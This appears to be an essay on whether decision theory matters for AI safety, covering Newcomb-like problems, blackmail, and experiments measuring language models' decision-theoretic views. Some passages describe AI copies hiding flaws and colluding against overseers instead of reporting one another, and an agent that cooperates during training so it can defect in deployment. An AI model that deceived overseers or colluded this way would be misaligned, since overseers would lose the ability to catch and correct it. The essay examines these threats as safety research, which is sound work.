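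How much this matters depends on how likely such a reader is. If there is a 1% chance that anyone will stake $1,000,000 on the launch code, starting with CDT costs $9,990 in expectation. A team might well accept that loss to avoid relying on a theory nobody has finished. The team could also keep its code secret until the AI has replaced itself, though secrecy would help less against a predictor who only needs to know that the team believes in CDT.

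Retro Blackmail, in which a researcher uses an AI's original code to decide whether to threaten it, has the same structure. Cohen's objections to the bullying of "offspring" don't apply here, because the researcher only has to predict whether the program in charge will pay, not know which program it came from. The charge of unfairness also fails, because the AI's opportunity to rewrite itself is part of the problem, and any agent that can be relied on to refuse avoids the threat, whatever its decision theory.

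Uncertainty about the blackmailer gives the CDT agent a better defense. Suppose the agent chooses a successor long before any threat and expects it to face one blackmailer, whose methods the successor won't be able to discover. With probability d, the blackmailer will check the successor's code and attack only if the successor would pay. Otherwise he will rely on the agent's original code, and the agent assumes that, at worst, he will attack regardless. A successor that always pays loses $100 million, and one that never pays loses $150 million × (1 − d) in expectation. The CDT agent therefore builds the one that never pays if d is above one third. A blackmailer who relies on the original code can foresee this, so he doesn't attack either. In the original Retro Blackmail problem, the blackmail succeeds because the AI knows which kind of blackmailer it faces.

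### Two boxes for a dollar each

Defenders of CDT can say that their agent never had the chance to get rich in Newcomb's problem. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) describe a problem in which a CDT agent could keep its money by walking away but chooses not to.

A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take. Her predictions are 75% accurate, and the buyer knows all this. Whichever box he buys has a 25% chance of containing the money, for an expected loss of 25 cents (0.25 × $3 − $1), so EDT and FDT agents decline.

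A CDT agent treats the contents of the boxes as fixed. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be its probabilities that the seller predicted no purchase, box 1 and box 2. Box 1 contains money with probability p₀ + p₂, and box 2 with probability p₀ + p₁. These probabilities sum to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is 50% or more. The agent expects to gain at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 by buying that box, so it buys. Once it has paid, it treats its choice as evidence and agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty.

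The scheme would still work if the seller were only 55% accurate rather than 75%, provided she put $2.10 in the boxes instead. The buyer would expect to gain at least 5 cents but would lose 5.5 cents on average. Cohen had said he wasn't much concerned about twin dilemmas because he didn't expect to meet one. That defense is weaker here, since anyone who can predict a CDT agent slightly better than chance has a reason to make it this offer.

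Tossing an unpredictable coin would protect the buyer from the basic version. But the seller could watch for coin tosses and empty both boxes if she saw one, so a CDT agent would refuse to toss and buy a box as before. If the buyer is a deterministic program whose code the seller has read, its choice cannot surprise her.

Oesterheld and Conitzer also added an earlier stage. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and offers the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to call off the sale for 20 cents. The CDT agent foresees that it will buy a box on Tuesday and lose 25 cents on average, so it pays the 20 cents. It loses money for certain, though it could have refused both offers and lost nothing. A causal decision theorist can explain why an agent would commit to one box before a predictor's scan and take two afterwards, since the scan ends the agent's influence over the boxes, but no such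 event happens between Monday and Tuesday.

The 20-cent loss depends on the agent being unable to bind itself on Monday, and Cohen's agent can bind itself. Whether this prevents a loss depends on when it can replace itself. If it can do so on Saturday, its choice of successor will affect the prediction, so it builds one that declines both offers and loses nothing. If it can do so only on Monday, the prediction is already fixed, and the agent evaluates successors with the same calculation it applies to the two boxes. A successor that buys the box more likely to contain money seems to be worth at least 50 cents, so the agent builds that one and turns down the 20-cent offer. It therefore takes on an expected loss of 25 cents to avoid a certain loss of 20 cents.

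Oesterheld and Conitzer considered a version of CDT that always follows the policy it would have committed to before its first decision in the problem. They called the approach promising but hard to specify, because its advice can depend on an irrelevant earlier decision. An agent following it that is scanned by a predictor on Friday and faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday would take one box if it had to decide on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, and both boxes otherwise. This version would also still lose money on the basic offer, which involves only one decision. Another repair they discussed has the agent consider several probability distributions and judge each option by the worst of them. That agent would decline the seller's boxes but still take both of Newcomb's. The offer is therefore a strong objection to standard CDT, and Oesterheld and Conitzer took it as a refutation, but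 someone can accept the objection and still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

### Beliefs about living in a simulation

A later proposal changes the agent's beliefs but keeps its decision rule. If a predictor works by simulating the agent, an agent facing the boxes in Newcomb's problem might wonder whether it is the simulation. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) studied to what extent this uncertainty can lead a causal decision theorist to follow the policy that is optimal when judged in advance.

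Suppose an agent facing Newcomb's problem thinks it is equally likely to be real or simulated, and would care about what the real agent gets even if it were simulated. If it is simulated, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in that box. If it is real, taking one box costs it $1,000. The expected gain from taking one box is therefore 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500, so a CDT agent takes one box for purely causal reasons.

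The same reasoning can cover an unreliable predictor. A predictor who is right 75% of the time behaves as if she tossed a coin, filled the box at random on heads, and ran a simulation on tails. The agent should put the chance that it is simulated at a quarter or a third, depending on a disputed question about how to assign such probabilities. Taking one box is then better on average by $249,250 or about $332,667, respectively.

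Cooper and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the policy that would have looked best in advance is always among those CDT can recommend, provided the agent has suitable beliefs about whether it is a simulation. Some of these beliefs are strange. In one example, a woman faces a prisoner's dilemma with a twin who reasons much as she does but less decisively, and she has to choose twice because a drug erases her memory in between. To reach the best policy, she must be six-sevenths confident that she is a simulation inside her twin's reasoning. The method also requires the other party's behavior to vary smoothly with the agent's policy. If that behavior changes abruptly, in some cases no reasonable set of such beliefs works.

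If Cohen's agent had beliefs like these, it might refuse the demand even in Retro Blackmail. Refusing in the researcher's simulation prevents the attack and saves at least $100 million, while refusing in reality, once the virus is out, costs an extra $50 million. If the agent assigns probability c to being in the simulation, it refuses when c is above one third. But if the researcher could predict the AI by proving a theorem about its code, without running anything like a simulation, the AI would have much less reason to think it might be inside one. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps identify with any prediction that is sure to match its choice, however the predictor arrives at it. An AI wouldn't necessarily adopt that view on its own, so its designers might have to build it in before launch.

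## Whether decision theory matters for AI safety, 2019–2026

Cohen concluded that new decision theories are not a priority for AI safety, since a CDT agent could find a better one for itself. In a separate forum discussion in 2019, Rob Bensinger of MIRI said that MIRI's main reason for studying decision theory had never been to keep CDT out of AI. CDT and EDT both recommend strange and inconsistent behavior in some problems, and he took this as a sign that researchers were confused about something basic in decision-making. Resolving that confusion might help them understand any system that optimizes for a goal. He didn't mind if an AI reasoned correctly by accident, as long as it ended up safe and its builders could still see the features that mattered for alignment.

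If the purpose of studying decision theory was to make AI's builders less confused, Cohen's argument doesn't count against it, because a causal decision theory (CDT) agent might replace itself with something excellent while its builders stayed as confused as before. But Bensinger's defense assumes that theories of rational choice tell us something about how decision-making systems work. Another participant, who was sympathetic to CDT, doubted this, arguing that learning that hedonistic utilitarianism is true would teach us little about computer science. Bensinger thought that turning decision rules into algorithms had already helped with other problems, such as logical uncertainty, the question of what probabilities an agent should give to mathematical claims it hasn't yet settled. That would be progress in theory, and making AI safer would take a further step.

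### Who would build a CDT agent?

Also in 2019, someone asked Buck Shlegeris, then at MIRI, why academic decision theorists were so skeptical of MIRI's theories. Shlegeris cited the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who thought the two groups were mostly asking different questions, and that updateless theories were obviously better suited to building AI than CDT or EDT. Shlegeris suspected this was too charitable to the philosophers, and wanted to hear whether skeptics of updateless theories really agreed that one shouldn't build a CDT agent.

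The participant sympathetic to CDT did agree, and knew of a few others with the same view. Philosophers usually treat CDT as a criterion for which acts are rational, while people in AI safety usually treat it as a procedure for an agent to run. Someone can accept the criterion and still refuse to build an agent that runs the procedure, because building an agent is an act with causal consequences, as with the predictor who reads an AI's launch code.

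Cohen's position is closer to these skeptics' than it first appears, because he also doesn't want the AI to keep following CDT. But he would let the AI choose its next program, while the skeptics would have the designers choose it.

Wei Dai, who proposed UDT, preferred a third approach, which was to put superhuman amounts of computation into philosophy before putting them into any particular decision theory. He thought any theory that people write down might have a flaw that other agents can exploit. Cohen's agent also improves its own decision-making, but it judges possible changes by CDT's standards, while Dai's AI would examine whether those standards are right.

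His main worry was that the AI would make a subtle philosophical mistake, such as simulating a rival for so long that it gave the rival a reason to commit to a harsh demand. He was less concerned that it would settle on CDT or Son-of-CDT. Yudkowsky had objected to the whole approach in 2012. He argued that philosophical problems are hard because we don't know which procedure would output the right answer, and that faster computers don't help with that. Someone who can't say what would count as solving decision theory will also have trouble telling whether an AI has solved it.

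### Copies that police each other

By this time some safety researchers had a reason to want an AI that reasons causally. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) noted that several proposals for controlling AI rely on agents to police one another, in the hope that each will do best by exposing the others. But some decision theories let similar agents cooperate for mutual benefit in such a situation, and the agents might then collude against their overseers.

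Suppose that two copies of an AI review each other's work, and that each has hidden a flaw in its own. A copy gains 1 by reporting the other's flaw and loses 3 if the other reports its flaw. If both report, each gets −2, and if both keep quiet, each gets 0. This is the twin prisoner's dilemma again, except that the overseers want the copies to defect, which here means reporting. A CDT agent reports, because reporting is better by 1 whatever the other copy does. An EDT agent that thinks the other copy will match its choice with probability q expects −3(1 − q) from keeping quiet and 1 − 3q from reporting, so it keeps quiet if q is above two thirds.

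MacDermott and colleagues drew decision problems as causal graphs with one node for the agent's act and another for its decision rule. CDT intervenes on the act, whereas FDT intervenes on the rule, in a model where changing the rule changes it in every copy of the agent. They also considered updateless CDT, which intervenes on the rule in that agent alone. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can see into both boxes, and the predictor put in the million only if she expected the agent to leave the thousand behind on seeing the million.

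| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent version | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EDT** | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| **CDT** | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| **Updateless CDT** | One box | One box | Defect |
| **FDT** | One box | One box | Cooperate |

An overseer might well want updateless CDT, which does well against predictors and still informs on its copies. So the argument for causal reasoning does not support taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

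The protection is also limited because it assumes that each copy cares about its own score. If both copies want the flawed code to go into use, a CDT agent has an ordinary causal reason to keep quiet. Copies that meet repeatedly can reward each other's silence. And a CDT agent that can rewrite itself before anyone copies it will choose a program that cooperates with its copies. Cohen's argument depends on the agent's freedom to rewrite itself, and that freedom would remove this safety benefit.

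### Lonely CDT

In *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, Shimi and Hubinger (2021) proposed a version of CDT that gives up this freedom. They wanted to rule out deception but found it too hard to define, so they aimed for myopia, a broader property that would exclude it. A myopic agent tends to do what looks best now instead of biding its time.

Xu and Hubinger explained in *Open Problems with Myopia* (2021) that making an agent care only about the present step might not be enough to make it act short-sightedly. Suppose that pressing a button gives an agent 1 point now and takes 10 points from whichever agent acts at the next step. A short-sighted agent should press. But if the agent assumes that the one before it made the same choice, it expects a total of −9 if it presses and 0 if it doesn't, so it doesn't press. A CDT agent would treat the earlier choice as fixed and press.

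Ordinary CDT still permits deception by causal means, since misleading an overseer today can cause a better outcome tomorrow. LCDT, short for "lonely CDT", changes the causal model that the agent uses when it decides:

1. The agent finds every path in the model that leads from its act to another agent's decision, including decisions that it will make itself in the future.
2. It cuts the last link in each of those paths.
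3. It replaces each disconnected decision with a fixed probability distribution, based on a prior about its own act.
4. It chooses the act with the best consequences in the altered model.

The agent therefore decides as if nobody will react to what it does. It can still learn from experience that people do react, because it makes the cuts only when deciding.

One of Shimi and Hubinger's tests has a training stage followed by a deployment stage, and the agent can't tell which one it is in. Defecting in training earns 1 point and ends the game. Cooperating in training earns nothing and leads to deployment, where defecting earns 4 points and cooperating earns nothing. An agent that always defects gets 1 point, whereas one that cooperates three eighths of the time averages about 1.56. A CDT agent will therefore sometimes cooperate in the hope of defecting later. An LCDT agent assumes its act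 can't influence the overseer in training, so it is indifferent between the two acts there, and only the 4 points for defecting in deployment affect its choice. It therefore always defects, and the overseer catches it in training.

Cohen wanted the agent to start with CDT because it would then replace CDT, whereas Shimi and Hubinger wanted their agent to stay unchanged. An LCDT agent sees no benefit in rewriting itself because it assumes that its future decisions won't change. Cohen's agent would install FDT to trade with the partner who deals only with FDT agents. An LCDT agent would keep its program because it assumes that the partner won't respond, and it would get nothing.

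This method severely limits the agent. Shimi and Hubinger admit that their agent couldn't ask a person to open a door, since it would see no connection between the request and the door opening. They thought it could still be useful for simulating other systems, such as a person who can consult many copies of themselves. The method also requires the agent's model to label every agent correctly. If the model represents a human as a collection of mechanical parts, the agent doesn't cut the connection between its actions and the human's, and can deceive that human as before.

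A commenter pointed out that the cuts also don't stop an LCDT agent from changing the consequences of a person's choice without influencing the choice. If the agent expects someone to press button A, it can rewire the buttons so that A does what B used to do. One reply was that the agent would have no motive to hide the rewiring, so overseers could notice and correct it. The commenter feared that repeated correction would leave only the tricks that overseers fail to notice.

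### What language models say

Cohen, Shimi and Hubinger all describe agents whose builders specify a decision rule. In *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, Oesterheld (2019) had already separated the question of which decision theory is right from the question of how to implement one in an AI. The second question is unusually hard to answer for today's language models, because developers train them on text and then reward them for good answers, without writing down a formula for expected utility.

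Researchers therefore have to test an AI's decision theory after building it. Their main tool is DTBench, a set of 537 multiple-choice questions from the safety organization Redwood Research about Newcomb-like problems. According to the research group Epoch AI, 407 of these test capability and have objectively correct answers. They ask, for example, what a given theory recommends in a given case, and random guessing would score 40% on them. The other 130 ask about attitudes, such as whether one should take one box, and have no agreed answers. Some never mention decision theory and ask, for example, whether to vote.

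Oesterheld wrote most of the questions, and a second expert, Emery Cooper, checked the answers. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 98% of the capability questions right. A model that scores this high is unlikely to favor a theory merely because it misunderstands what the theory recommends.

In 2026 the DTBench team found that more capable Claude models favor CDT less. The correlation between models' capability scores and their preference for answers that go against CDT was 0.97 for Claude models, about 0.8 across all developers' models, and 0.55 for OpenAI's. DTBench doesn't separate EDT from FDT, but when asked directly, models usually say they prefer FDT or UDT.

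One possible explanation is that better reasoners see what is wrong with CDT. But the correlation between the attitudes of Anthropic's flagship models and their release dates was also 0.97, so anything else that Anthropic changed steadily over those years would fit equally well. People who discussed the result suggested several such causes:

- Anthropic may have trained later models on more text from LessWrong, where most people take one box.
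- Models may have become better at guessing which answer their developer or user wants.
- Training in which several agents work together may favor cooperation.
- Other companies may have trained their models on Claude's answers, which would help to explain the weaker trend elsewhere.

One commenter reported that Claude Fable took two boxes by default, but took one box when told to set aside philosophers' consensus and think for itself. The attitude questions may therefore partly measure whom the model defers to.

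### Training Kimi to defect

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes an August 2026 experiment that tested one way training could change these attitudes. The experiment trained Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 32 versions of the twin prisoner's dilemma. It used reinforcement learning, which makes responses that earn high rewards more likely. Each player got 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 2, or 10 in some versions, and the cooperator got −1.

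Kimi reliably recognized the prisoner's dilemma even though the prompts avoided words such as "prisoner" and "defect". In one prompt, two market vendors running the same model each choose whether to hold their prices or cut them. In another, the model writes a haiku, and mentioning a river counts as cooperating.

At each training step, Kimi produced 16 responses to each prompt. The researchers scored each response by its average payoff against the other 15, and reinforced it according to how far that score was above or below the group's average. Suppose that eight responses cooperate and eight defect, with a payoff of 2 for defecting alone:

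| Response | Meets | Score | Compared with group average of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperates** | 7 cooperators, 8 defectors | (7 − 8) / 15 ≈ −0.07 | −0.57 |
| **Defects** | 8 cooperators, 7 defectors | (8 × 2) / 15 ≈ 1.07 | +0.57 |

Whenever some of the 16 cooperate and others defect, training makes defection more likely and cooperation less likely. If all 16 cooperate, each scores 1, so none is above average and the training doesn't reinforce cooperation. Over 70 steps Kimi moved toward defecting, even though two defectors earn less than two cooperators. In 2021, Linsefors, Oesterheld and two colleagues had proved a related result for problems where rewards depend on an agent's policy as well as its act. In these problems, a common class of learning algorithms can settle only on policies that fit CDT, provided the agent explores enough.

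Training also moved Kimi's stated philosophical views toward CDT, which was a less obvious outcome. The researchers asked it 1,000 times which decision theory is correct, and it was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT after training. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from EDT to CDT and 2 moved the other way, a net shift equal to about 32% of the questions where Kimi had favored EDT.

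Most of those 24 questions involved copies, predictors or several parties, as the training did. Only three were abstract, and both answers that moved toward EDT were to abstract questions, so the benchmark alone is weak evidence of a change in abstract views. The direct question about the correct theory is better evidence, as is a question that mentions the popularity of one-boxing on LessWrong and asks whether the model agrees more with EDT or CDT. Kimi chose CDT in 11.8% of about 1,000 samples before training and in 25.4% afterwards.

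An EDT agent could also defect here. Kimi's responses vary at random, so two copies can choose differently. Suppose an EDT agent thinks its rate of cooperation is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. If it cooperates, it should put the chance that its copy does so at two thirds, for an expected payoff of 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. If it defects, it should put that chance at one third, for an expected payoff of 2 × 1/3 = 2/3. Defecting has the higher expected payoff, so it defects. Kimi could have learned to defect this way and kept its old opinions, but it became more favorable to CDT, perhaps because its training texts associate CDT with defection.

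The researchers think it very unlikely that companies will train models on games this close to the twin prisoner's dilemma. They expect more ordinary multi-agent training to push toward CDT less strongly, but companies might do far more of it. A company could also reward a team for its total score. In Kimi's game with the payoff of 2, cooperating raises the pair's total by 1 whatever the other player does, so this training would favor cooperation. It might not discourage causal reasoning, since a CDT agent that cared about the total would cooperate too. One commenter expected commercial pressure to produce models that act like Son-of-CDT and cooperate when cooperating is useful, but not models that care about multiverse-wide cooperation.

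### Choosing a decision theory through training

Developers of language models can't simply follow Cohen's recommendation to start with CDT. They choose training texts and rewards, and a reward meant to improve bargaining or teamwork can change a model's decision theory without anyone intending it. A company that agreed with Cohen might end up with a model that favors FDT. When the Kimi researchers asked Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol which decision theory is correct, each named FDT 100 times out of 100.

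A model's answers to questions about decision theory may not predict what it does. After its training, Kimi answered "yes" 18 times out of 20 when asked whether it is irrational to cooperate in a twin prisoner's dilemma. It never answered "yes" when asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behavior in the same dilemma, because its reasoning then concluded that cooperating is rational. In an informal test in early 2026, a forum participant reduced the $1 million prize in Newcomb's problem to $1,001. Grok and DeepSeek both calculated that taking one box was worth about $990 and taking two was worth about $1,010. DeepSeek switched to two boxes, as EDT and FDT would recommend on those figures, but Grok still took one.

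In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) studied models' choices instead of their opinions. They had nine models play a prisoner's dilemma and told them how similar the other player was, from 0% to 100%. Six models, including Kimi K2.6 without the extra training, always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of runs at 80% similarity but never at higher levels, which is hard to reconcile with either CDT or EDT. Each figure comes from only ten runs, and some models cooperated even when told that the similarity score was unavailable.

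Cohen's argument requires an AI that weighs causal consequences correctly when it decides which program should replace it, not just one that generally favors CDT. A model whose answer depends on the wording of the question, or varies from one sample to the next, might choose a different successor each time. DTBench, the Kimi experiment and the similarity tests all used questions or short games, and none had a model choose its own replacement.
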